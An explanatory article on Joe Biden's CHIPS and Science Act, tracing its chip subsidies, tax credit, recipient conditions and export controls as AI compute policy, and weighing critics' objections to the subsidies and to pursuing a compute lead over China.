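# Joe Biden's CHIPS and Science Act and AI compute strategy

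## What the Act pays for and how an AI chip is made

The CHIPS and Science Act is a United States law that subsidises domestic chip factories and authorises spending on scientific research. President Joe Biden signed it on 9 August 2022, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and generative AI became a public concern. His officials later presented the law as a foundation of American leadership in AI. Chip factories matter to AI because they make the chips that provide compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of this compute, and in 2022 hardly any of them were made in American factories.

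### From design to finished processor

*Semiconductors* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides chip production into three broad stages: design, manufacture on silicon wafers, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. An AI processor also needs a special kind of memory from a separate factory. One example is the H100, which the Californian company Nvidia announced in March 2022 and AI developers soon bought in very large numbers.

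Nvidia's engineers used specialised software to design the chip, laying out some 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations. Nvidia owns no factory. The United States was strongest in design, and American companies also led in much of the equipment that chip factories use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes.

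The design then went to Taiwan, where Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the H100 in its fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Machines there coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, project one layer of the pattern onto it, etch that layer into the surface, and repeat these steps for weeks. The H100 is a logic chip, meaning that it processes data rather than storing it as a memory chip does. It was also a leading-edge chip, made with the most advanced manufacturing processes in commercial use. In 2022 only TSMC and Samsung of South Korea sold manufacturing of that grade to outside customers, and both relied on lithography machines built only by the Dutch company ASML.

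The American share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those figures cover chips of every age and kind. More relevant to AI, the United States made none of the most advanced chips, according to the fact sheet the White House (2022) issued on the day of the signing, and East Asia accounted for 75 percent of all production.

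AI processors use high-bandwidth memory because they can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers. To make it, manufacturers stack memory chips, run connections vertically through the stack and place it right beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominated the market in 2022, with the American company Micron a distant third. The White House put the US share of production for memory chips of all kinds at less than 2 percent.

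Advanced packaging joins a processor and its memory so that they work as one unit. For the H100, TSMC did this by mounting the processor and memory stacks on a thin slice of silicon full of fine wiring, also in Taiwan. A wafer that TSMC made in Arizona would therefore have had to be flown to Asia for packaging before an AI company could use it. Subsidizing wafer fabs alone could raise American output of leading-edge logic and still leave the country unable to finish an AI processor at home.

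### How Congress came to pass it

Congress created the subsidy programme a year and a half before funding it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 permitted the Secretary of Commerce to support the building, expansion and modernisation of chip facilities, but it provided no money. In American budget law, an authorisation permits spending up to a limit, and a separate appropriation provides the money.

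The Congressional Research Service lists several reasons members of Congress gave in 2021 for funding the domestic chip industry: the United States had lost ground to China, it had too little domestic capacity for defence needs, and importers had trouble getting chips during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Senate passed a broad research and competitiveness bill in June 2021, and the House passed its own version in 2022. Negotiators began reconciling the two in May 2022, but the talks stalled and the Senate wrote a new bill from selected parts of both, according to the American Council on Education's *President Signs CHIPS and Science Act, Investing Billions in Research* (2022). The Senate put the text into an unrelated spending bill, which is why the law's official title still refers to appropriations for the legislative branch.

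The Senate approved the package on 27 July 2022 by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. The House passed it the next day by 243 to 187. Twenty-four House Republicans voted for it, as did every Democrat except one, who voted "present", according to the tax advisers at EY (2022).

### The $52.7 billion for chips

Division A of the CHIPS and Science Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117–167*, 2022) appropriates $52.7 billion through four funds. The largest, the CHIPS for America Fund, holds $50 billion and has two parts.

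| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Factory incentives, Department of Commerce | $39 billion |
| Chip research, Department of Commerce | $11 billion |
| Microelectronics work, Department of Defense | $2 billion |
| International supply-chain and telecommunications security, Department of State | $0.5 billion |
| Workforce training, National Science Foundation | $0.2 billion |

A further $1.5 billion for wireless networks sits outside that total.

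Congress released $19 billion of the $39 billion for factories at once and $5 billion in each of the next four fiscal years, the last of which ended in September 2026. Money the department has not spent stays available. Congress reserved $2 billion of the first instalment for older kinds of chips, the kind used in cars and weapons, and told the Secretary to fund both advanced and mature production. The text does not set aside a share for AI processors, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in Division A.

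The Act's research money fits AI's needs more closely. The first instalment included $2 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research body, and $2.5 billion for an advanced packaging programme.

The Secretary may use up to $6 billion of the factory money for the *cost* of loans and loan guarantees. In federal budgeting, that cost is roughly what the government expects to lose on a loan over its life, rather than the amount it lends. Congress let the $6 billion support up to $75 billion in lending, which assumes a loss of about 8 cents per dollar lent. Borrowers must show a reasonable prospect of repayment, and no loan may run longer than 25 years.

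### Why $280 billion misleads

Press accounts in 2022 usually called the law a $280 billion act. Direct appropriations for chips and wireless networks come to $54.2 billion, less than a fifth of that. Official estimates put the tax credit at about $24 billion. Nearly all the rest is in Division B, which covers science, where Congress mostly authorised spending without appropriating the money.

Ambrose (2022), in *Biden Signs CHIPS and Science Act*, written for the American Institute of Physics, pointed out that the chip provisions carried mandatory funding, while much of the science portion would depend on later appropriations. Congress had often given science agencies far less than it had authorised. The Act only authorised the $10 billion for regional technology hubs, for example, though the White House named artificial intelligence first among the industries the hubs might build up.

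The law's explicit AI provisions are all in Division B. Section 10232 gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, duties that include measurement research on advanced chips and hardware for AI systems. NIST must also support technical standards that promote "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", according to the codified text in the legal database Counsel Stack. Section 10360, in the part on the National Science Foundation, provides for a study of AI research capacity. Sections 10104 and 10374 cover scientific computing more generally, the first through the Department of Energy's advanced scientific computing programme and the second through advanced computing at the foundation. None of these provisions buys compute on the scale of a commercial data centre. The Act could affect the supply of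 AI chips only through Division A and the tax credit.

### What recipients must do in return

The Commerce Department pays out a company's grant, or direct funding, only as the company proves that it has met agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. According to GAO, the contracts use three kinds of date. A company loses no money if it misses a milestone's anticipated completion date, but it forfeits the payment tied to that milestone if it misses the due date. The clawback date applies to the whole project, and if the company has not finished by then, the department may demand back what it has already paid.

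Foreign companies can apply, but they must spend the money on facilities in the United States. Recipients must pay construction workers the prevailing local wage and make commitments to their workers and communities. Projects also had to pass federal environmental review until Congress exempted some of them in the Building Chips in America Act.

The Commerce Department introduced profit sharing through its own rules. Its first call for applications, in February 2023, required any company receiving more than $150 million in direct funding to hand over part of its returns if they ran well above the company's projections, up to 75 percent of the grant. The requirement was meant to recover money from companies whose projects needed less help than they had claimed.

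A recipient may not use the award to buy back its own shares or pay dividends, but it may still spend its other money on both. A firm whose construction bills the government has partly covered may therefore have more of its own cash for shareholders. The restriction on China is stronger. For ten years from the award, neither the recipient nor its corporate affiliates may materially expand chipmaking capacity in China or another "foreign country of concern". Congress made exceptions for older technology, which for logic chips means the 28-nanometre generation and earlier. A company may keep running its existing plants for such chips, and may add capacity for them if the output mainly serves the local market.

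A recipient that plans an expansion must notify the Secretary, who has 90 days to rule on it. If the plan breaks the agreement, the company gets 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. Otherwise the Secretary must recover the entire award, unless the company accepts measures that reduce the risk to national security. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix ran fabs in China when the law passed, so the clause placed the greatest demands on the companies whose skills the United States wanted to attract.

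### The tax credit

The Act's other large subsidy is a tax credit, which is separate from the $52.7 billion and has no fixed budget. Section 48D of the tax code, which the Act created, originally gave companies a credit worth 25 percent of their investment in plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit covers buildings and machinery but not office space. Any company that meets the definition gets the credit without having to compete for it. A company that owes less tax than the credit is worth can take the difference in cash, which helps new fabs because they may lose money for years. Under the credit's own China rule, the Treasury can take back the whole amount if the company expands advanced production in China within ten years.

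For many projects, the Act's tax credit is worth more than its grants, although debate has focused on the grants. A 25 percent credit on $20 billion of qualifying investment is worth $5 billion. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025, which makes the credit worth $7 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculated that Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion covered 12.8 percent of its planned spending in Texas. A grant covering the same share of a $20 billion project would be about $2.6 billion, roughly half of the credit at the old rate and little more than a third of it at the new one.

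Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* stresses that a company's credit depends on two separate dates. The rate depends on when the property enters service, and is 25 percent from the start of 2023 and 35 percent from the start of 2026. If a company brought $8 billion of that $20 billion into service in 2025 and the other $12 billion in 2026, its credit would be $2 billion plus $4.2 billion, or $6.2 billion. To be eligible at all, a project must begin construction by 31 December 2026. A fab that breaks ground in December 2026 and opens in 2029 earns the full 35 percent, while one that breaks ground in January 2027 earns nothing.

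Congress did not change that deadline when it raised the rate, and by early December 2026 it had still not extended it. An extension has public support from members of both parties. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee called for one in August, and a House bill would carry the credit through 2031 and open it to makers of chip materials, as Leddy reported in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host Samsung's and TSMC's American fabs, introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years. It went to the Finance Committee, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24. Chipmakers' trade groups were pressing for a vote before the year ended.

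## The Biden administration's case: leading in AI requires making the chips

Division A never mentions AI, and Biden barely mentioned it when he signed the law. He spoke mostly about cars, jobs, missiles and China. He said a single vehicle could contain up to 3,000 chips, and that higher car prices, which he linked to the chip shortage, had accounted for a third of core inflation the year before. He cited an estimate that the Act would create more than a million construction jobs in six years. He recalled visiting the Alabama factory that makes Javelin missiles for Ukraine, and warned that future weapons would depend even more on advanced chips, of which the United States made "zero percent" while China was trying to pull ahead. In the White House transcript, AI appears once, between quantum computing and biotechnology in a list of industries that the Act's research funding would help the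 country to lead.

Lowering car prices and leading in AI require different chip factories. In *The CHIPS Act and a Long-term Vision for America’s Technological Leadership*, a February 2023 speech at Georgetown University, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described Ford workers who had worked only three full weeks in the previous year because the company could not get chips for things as simple as windscreen wipers. Those are old, cheap chips that are no use for training a language model, and a leading-edge fab would not have helped Ford get them.

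### From a couple of generations ahead to the largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022, five weeks after the signing, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave chips a larger strategic role in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. He expected three families of technology to matter most over the coming decade: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He called them "force multipliers" because progress in each speeds up work in many other fields. The computing family included microelectronics, quantum systems and AI.

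Sullivan then changed the aim of policy towards China. The United States had long used what he called a "sliding scale" for export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. It tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, so as American technology advanced, companies could sell China better goods and China could improve at the same pace. Sullivan said this no longer suited the times. According to the text the White House released, he said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The new aim gave officials a reason to slow China's progress as well as speed up their own country's.

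He presented the CHIPS Act and export controls as parts of one strategy, in which the Act would invest in American science and industry and the controls would protect the results. He also pointed to the Act's limits on recipients' expansion in China, which are part of both the investment and the protection.

Two weeks later, Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, spoke at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *US-China Relations Through the Lens of Technology Competition* (2022). The moderator, Chris Meserole, asked him whether the Act's aim was to make enough chips for the economy or to stay at the forefront of AI. Chhabra replied that technological leadership and a secure supply chain were both critical objectives.

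Chhabra was more specific about AI when Meserole turned to exports. The Commerce Department had just restricted Nvidia's sales of its most advanced AI chips. Chhabra explained that the limits combined a chip's computing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, because the worry was what a buyer could do with many chips connected together. He named large language models and weapons development among the uses that concerned officials. ChatGPT appeared two months later. Some of Biden's officials were thinking about compute for language models well before the public was, but their focus then was on keeping it from China, and the link to American factories came later.

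### The October 2022 export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, put Sullivan's aim into regulations. The bureau noted that China had announced plans to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was already using advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance of its citizens. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says the rules are meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to further develop AI and supercomputers, for uses contrary to American interests.

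The bureau restricted finished chips first, requiring a licence to sell specified high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials would refuse these licences by default. Nvidia's chips were made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would have missed many of them. The bureau therefore extended its authority to certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software.

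It also restricted the means of making chips, so that China could not simply replace what it could no longer buy. Suppliers needed a licence to send controlled equipment to any fab in China working beyond a set level of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds:

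- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, if they use the three-dimensional transistors typical of newer designs;
- working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less;
- storage memory (NAND flash) with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for fabs owned by Chinese companies faced a presumption of denial. Officials would decide case by case for fabs in China owned by multinationals, including Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. The bureau reasoned that China had deliberately blurred the line between its civilian and military industries, so a control that depended on knowing the end user would miss too much military use.

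The October export controls were the other half of the policy behind the CHIPS Act. The administration sought a lead over China by using grants and tax credits to raise American capacity and export licences to limit China's. The controls also applied to companies that had never sought a grant, whereas the Act's China clause binds only those that accept its money.

The bureau brought its controls into force in three steps between 7 and 21 October, but the Commerce Department did not invite its first applications for factory grants until the following February, and a fab takes years to build. For most of Biden's term, then, any effect on the compute gap with China had to come mainly from the controls.

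### Raimondo puts AI at the centre

In her Georgetown speech, Raimondo set the programme's goals for 2030. The United States would have at least two new clusters of leading-edge logic fabs, each with its own suppliers and research facilities, and several high-volume plants for advanced packaging. American fabs would also make advanced memory at a competitive cost and produce more of the older chips used in cars, medical devices and weapons. She said Taiwan alone made 92 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, but denied that the administration wanted self-sufficiency. Raimondo was speaking nearly three months after ChatGPT's release, and she mentioned AI once, as one of several technologies that a new research centre might advance.

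A year later, AI was Raimondo's main reason for urgency. She spoke on 26 February 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the prepared text, *Investing in Leading-Edge Technology*, she said that generative AI had not been part of anyone's vocabulary when Congress debated the Act, but was now driving extraordinary demand for chips. Training a single frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, took tens of thousands of leading-edge chips. She said American companies designed those chips and led in building the models, but the United States did not manufacture or package any of the chips.

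On stage she went further. "You can't lead in AI if you don't lead in making leading-edge chips," she said, according to the transcript in CSIS's *An Update on CHIPS Act Implementation* (2024). The line is not in her prepared text, and it is hard to accept as stated, because she said moments later that the United States *did* lead in AI, at a time when it made none of those chips. Her more careful claim was that the lead rested on a "shaky foundation". On that reading, a country can lead for years with imported chips but can lose its supply because of events abroad that it does not control, and the rest of the administration's case depends only on this weaker claim.

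Having seen the companies' applications, Raimondo then set out what became the programme's best-known target. She expected the department's investments to put the United States on track to make roughly 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero. The department had planned to spend about $28 billion of its $39 billion in factory incentives on leading-edge manufacturing, but leading-edge chipmakers had asked for more than $70 billion. She chose to favour projects that would be running by 2030 and to turn away good ones that would open later.

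Charles Wessner, a CSIS adviser, asked Raimondo whether the money was enough to reach the 20 percent goal, noting that TSMC had spent $30 billion on its facilities in the previous year and China's national chip fund $41 billion. She thought it was, but said the country might eventually need a second CHIPS Act. She argued that the United States did not have to match China dollar for dollar because the biggest buyers of leading-edge chips were American, among them Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. She also said the tax credit made the limited grant money go further.

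The 20 percent target is a loose measure of AI chip supply. It counts leading-edge logic of every kind, including the processors in phones and laptops, so the country could reach it while making few AI chips. It also leaves out the other parts of an AI processor. Raimondo wanted leading-edge memory made in America "at scale" and a complete domestic supply chain from raw silicon to advanced packaging, but she set no percentage for either.

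### AI in the orders on chips, and chips in the orders on AI

Biden first included chips in his AI policy as a matter of competition between companies. He issued Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI safety and development, on 30 October 2023 (White House, 2023). In Section 5.3(b), he told the Secretary of Commerce how to carry out Division A, on the premise that "semiconductors power AI technologies" and that their availability is critical to competition in AI.

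Biden's instructions were mostly about small firms. The National Semiconductor Technology Center was to have a flexible membership structure that would attract start-ups and small firms. The Secretary was to give small companies more access to equipment, data, design technology and training, and to consider funding terms that would open research facilities to start-ups designing AI chips. Biden did not tell the department to favour AI processors when it awarded factory grants, and the clause does not mention Taiwan. The instructions might have helped a start-up with a promising chip design, but they would not have changed where the chip was made.

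A year later, the administration's concern was national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, contains the plainest official statement of the link between compute and national power. Biden wrote that under the "current paradigm", AI development "depends heavily on computational resources". To maintain its lead, he argued, the United States had to keep developing the world's most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced AI computing facilities.

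"Developing" is a broader word than "making", and American companies were already developing the best AI chips without making them. The memorandum includes manufacturing as a subject for study. Biden asked the director of the National Economic Council to assess the American AI industry's strengths and the risks to those strengths, and suggested covering the design, manufacture and packaging of AI chips. He told the intelligence agencies to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them. Both assessments were due within 180 days, by April 2025, three months after he left office.

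Officials presented the CHIPS Act as AI policy when they publicized the memorandum. In a fact sheet, the White House said that advanced AI systems need large volumes of advanced chips and that Biden had "led the way" by signing the Act. This description fits what the Act could do for AI, but nothing in his signing speech suggests that he signed it for that purpose.

Biden did not try to give American-made chips a guaranteed market in AI until his last week in office. On 14 January 2025 he ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) requires developers to buy an "appropriate share" of their leading-edge logic chips, measured by value, from American fabs as far as practicable.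 Otherwise, they would need an approved plan to qualify American-made chips (test and accept them for use in their data centres) as soon as they could.

This condition addressed a new fab's need for customers willing to move orders from Taiwan, which subsidies don't meet. But Biden left the two departments to decide the share, and a developer could offer a plan instead and open with imported chips. The wording also covers only where a chip is fabricated, so a developer could apparently have met the condition with processors made in Arizona, packaged in Taiwan and fitted with Korean memory.

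The day before, the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced a much wider rule on chip exports, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The October 2022 controls had targeted China. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the new rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced computing chips and also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models. Countries received allocations of total computing power, according to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but data-centre operators that met security standards could obtain separate authorisations that did not count against a country's allocation.

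The bureau was now trying to influence where AI chips ran, regardless of who made them. Exporters had 120 days before most of the requirements applied. The Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The argument, premise by premise

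Put together from these speeches and documents, the case for treating chip factories as AI policy has four premises:

1. A country's power in AI depends on how much compute it has.
2. Compute depends on leading-edge chips.
3. Nearly all of those chips come from Taiwan.
4. China could cut off or seize Taiwan's production.

If all four hold, the United States cannot count on keeping its lead in AI unless it makes more of the chips itself.

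Factory subsidies can change only the concentration of production in Taiwan, not the importance of compute or the other things AI requires. In the memorandum, Biden attributed recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's research spending and larger sets of training data. In a White House statement the same day, Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council, credited the American lead to private innovation, talent, chip design, the allocation of capital and abundant compute. She did not include chip manufacturing in that list, but named it as a future need along with three things a chip subsidy does not supply: data centres, clean energy and skilled workers.

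Logic fabs alone would not secure the supply of AI processors, so Raimondo's goals for memory and packaging matter as much to the argument as her 20 percent target for logic chips.

The subsidies work mainly as insurance against losing Taiwan's output. In an ordinary year, making a chip in Arizona instead of Taiwan gives American developers no more compute, unless the new fab adds to the world's total capacity. But suppose that by 2030 the United States made 20 of every 100 leading-edge logic chips, Taiwan 65 and other countries 15. If Taiwan's output stopped, the world would have 35 left, and American fabs would be making 57 percent of them. The United States would be in a strong position compared with other countries, but it would still face a severe shortage, since American companies buy much of the original 100. Data centres already running would keep their chips, so the shortage would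 first slow the growth of compute.

Export controls depend on a different part of the argument, that AI power comes from compute and compute from advanced chips. If so, denying China those chips should weaken it, wherever the factories are. But the controls need cooperation from the companies and governments that supply the chips and chipmaking machines. Chhabra said it made no sense to restrict a product if a firm in another country would take over the sales.

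Biden's officials said least about the danger to Taiwan, although their argument depends on it. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Biden did not mention Taiwan in his signing speech, and Raimondo, in her prepared 2024 remarks, warned only against relying too heavily on "one part of the world". An American fab would reduce the damage from a war or blockade but would do little to prevent one, which is a task for diplomacy and military deterrence. When Meserole asked how technology policy affected Taiwan, Chhabra deferred to the president on the island's defence. He said Taiwan would remain central to the chip supply chain even as the United States, Europe, India and Japan built their own factories.

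## The case against: objections to the subsidies and to the pursuit of a compute lead

Most objections to the subsidies are compatible with those four premises. A critic can accept that AI needs advanced chips and that Taiwan makes too large a share of them, and still doubt that the government had to pay companies to build in America, or that it paid for the right things. Critics of pursuing a compute lead go further and question whether the United States gains anything by holding China back.

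### Would the companies have built anyway?

President Donald Trump called the Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in his address to Congress on 4 March 2025. He asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to dismantle it, as Kluge recounts in *Where the CHIPS Fell* (2025). Trump said chipmakers were coming to avoid his tariffs, so the government did not need to give them money. One example was TSMC, which had announced another $100 billion for Arizona the day before, without a new grant.

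If a company has already decided to build a $20 billion fab, a $2.6 billion grant adds no capacity, and the benefit goes to shareholders. Chipmakers also had commercial reasons to build in the United States, since Raimondo herself said that the biggest buyers of leading-edge chips were American. A tariff would strengthen those reasons and raise revenue. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, planned a broad tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

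Pat Gelsinger, who was running Intel when it won the Act's largest grant, argued in November 2026 that tariffs and the tax credit cannot replace each other. According to 박's summary of his article, he wrote that a tariff gives a company a reason to build in America and the credit makes the investment financially possible. Tariffs also raise the price of imported chips for AI developers during the years it takes to build a fab. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates the cost of such tariffs at about $180 billion a year, more than three times what Congress appropriated for chips in 2022. CCIA lobbies for technology companies, some of which would pay those tariffs, and wide exemptions would presumably reduce the cost.

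Tariffs also cannot explain the first wave of projects. By early 2023, two years before Trump returned to office, TSMC had decided to build a second factory in Phoenix and Micron had pledged up to $100 billion in New York, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. Both companies might still have made these investments for their customers' sake, even without the Act.

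Trump's request made little progress in Congress. Kluge reports that Senator Cornyn, who had voted for the Act, thought repeal unlikely. Four months after the speech, Congress raised the tax credit to 35 percent in a bill that Trump signed.

### A tax credit in the middle of an AI boom

Adam Michel, director of tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026) that the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out is to let that credit, Section 48D, expire on schedule at the end of December.

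Michel accepts some tax breaks that help AI companies. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (2026) he defended rules open to businesses generally, such as sales tax exemptions for business inputs. He made a similar case to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in *Tax Cuts are Better than Central Planning* (2024), praising the 2017 tax law for letting companies deduct new investments in full. Section 48D fails his test because it favours one industry. It benefits data centres indirectly, by lowering the cost of the fabs that make their chips, at a time when data centre owners are buying as many chips as they can get.

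The boom also makes the credit much more expensive. Read reports in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill* that SEMI, the chip industry's global trade association, projects that yearly investment in American fabs and packaging plants could more than triple, from $24 billion in 2025 to $81 billion by 2030. If Congress extended the credit and all of that investment qualified, it would cost the Treasury about $28 billion for a single year. In 2022, official estimates put the cost of the whole credit at about $24 billion.

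In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to widen the CHIPS Act tax credit further to include builders of AI data centres, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) says the request also covered parts for the electricity grid, and treats the request as a sign that taxpayers are already underwriting the AI boom.

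Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, supports subsidies for chip factories but not for data centres. In one week of August 2026, he called for an extension of the Section 48D credit and proposed, in a white paper published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), removing existing investment incentives for data centres and charging them a new excise tax. These positions are consistent if the credit is meant to determine where companies make chips, since companies are building data centres across the country without help.

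The best reply to Michel is that high demand for AI chips makes a fab profitable in Taiwan as well as in Arizona, so the boom alone gives a chipmaker no reason to choose Arizona. SEMI argues that other countries are bidding for the same factories, and cites South Korean incentives worth 20 to 30 percent of qualifying investment. Gelsinger points to flat-panel displays. China made almost none in 2004, but after heavy state funding it held 72 percent of the market for liquid-crystal displays by 2024, and Samsung and LG had left that business. He expects the same to happen with chips if the United States stops subsidizing them.

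The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that supports the tax credit, cites a forecast that the American share of capacity for advanced logic chips will reach 28 percent by 2032, from almost nothing in 2022. In *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), ITIF attributes this growth to the Act as a whole and considers the tax credit more important than the grants. But the forecast doesn't establish how much companies would build without the credit. That depends on how much more an American fab costs than an Asian one, and whether the 35 percent credit more than covers the difference.

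### Too many conditions, or too few

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who supported the Act's aims, complained in April 2023 that the administration was burdening it with too many others, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism". The Commerce Department wanted companies seeking more than $150 million to submit plans for providing childcare, recruiting disadvantaged workers and investing in the community, in addition to following the Act's own wage rules. Each requirement might be reasonable by itself, but companies had to plan for all of them and officials had to review the plans, in a programme justified by its urgency.

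Raimondo defended the childcare requirement as a way to get the factories built and staffed. The industry was short of workers, and she argued that it could not recruit enough women without childcare. Her argument is strong for childcare and training, which affect whether a fab opens on time, but weaker for community investment. Klein's objection also needs evidence that these conditions caused delays, because companies were negotiating milestones and going through environmental review in the same months, and either could have delayed an award by itself.

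Other critics think the conditions were too weak. In the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026), Miles Pollard and Connor Brown of the conservative Heritage Foundation criticise the limit on share buybacks, which covers only the award itself. GlobalFoundries won up to $1.5 billion in 2024 and announced $500 million of buybacks in 2026. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the left, reaches much the same conclusion in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. The department only gave preference to applicants who promised to avoid buybacks, and AI Now wants future AI subsidies to explicitly ban companies from buying back shares with any of their money.

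Pollard and Brown acknowledge that GlobalFoundries had reached its first two milestones in 2025. Like Trump's objection, the buyback complaint depends on whether the subsidy led to expansion that would not have happened otherwise. If GlobalFoundries would have expanded anyway, the grant freed up cash that it could return to shareholders. If not, the public got the factory space it paid for, and the buyback is a side issue. A stricter ban on buybacks might also lead a company with other places to build to turn the money down.

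### Fabs without the rest of the chain

Even if a company builds only because of the subsidy, it may build the wrong thing. *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper published three months after Biden signed the Act, called it a major step forward that would not meet its own goals. Kannan and Feldgoise noted that policymakers spoke of "manufacturing" but cited figures only for fabrication, which excludes packaging. Most of the world's packaging plants were in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Southeast Asia, exposed to the same risks of earthquakes and war as the fabs. Congress had allowed the Commerce Department to fund packaging but had not required it to spend any particular share of the money there.

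Kannan and Feldgoise found a second weakness among the suppliers. Japanese companies held 56 percent of the market for silicon wafers and 90 percent of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive film that fabs use to print a circuit. A fab that cannot get photoresist will stop production, whether it is in Arizona or Taiwan. No factory could solve the third problem. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic because they expected lower sales, and they were at the back of the queue when demand returned.

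The two authors wanted the government to define success by what would survive a crisis, which Raimondo's 20 percent target did not do. The government could, for example, set the share of military electronics whose production must continue through a supply shock in East Asia, then work out how much fabrication and packaging that would take.

In the administration's defence, the Act funded packaging research, and Raimondo included packaging plants in her goals for 2030 three months after the Carnegie paper. Fabs also take the longest to build, so there is a case for starting with them. But the order matters less than whether the packaging plants follow. James reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026) that in July 2026 Nvidia was still sending the Blackwell processors TSMC made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging.

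In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, welcomes a turn away from foundries, the fabs that make chips to other companies' designs. He wants public money to go to the bottlenecks in AI hardware, with allies supplying much of the rest. His main evidence is a set of awards to seven companies, proposed in the summer of 2026 and worth $874 million in total. GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million for equipment that moves data by light, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for machines that stack and connect chips. Large AI models spend much of their time moving data between chips, so improving these transfers can yield more useful compute from the same number of processors.

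However, these awards come to about 2 percent of the $39 billion for factories. They would also do little if Taiwan's fabs stopped, the emergency that worried Biden's officials, because better connections would not replace the missing processors. Cytera also counts on TSMC's planned $165 billion U.S. expansion to supply leading-edge capacity. The first round of grants supported TSMC's Arizona fabs, so his preferred policy partly relies on the one he is glad to see the government move away from.

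### Does denying chips to China speed it up?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had given Chinese companies the determination and government backing to develop faster. Huang had sales to lose, but his explanation is plausible. A Chinese AI developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei, even if the chips are worse. The supplier gains revenue and learns from the customer's complaints. The controls effectively give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market, which Biden tried to arrange for American fabs only in his last week in office.

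American companies also lose income they could have spent on research. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate from the US Chamber of Commerce that losing all chip sales to China would cost $83 billion a year in revenue and $12 billion in research spending. This is a worst case, since the controls cover only advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Like Chhabra, the Council warned that foreign suppliers could take over the lost sales.

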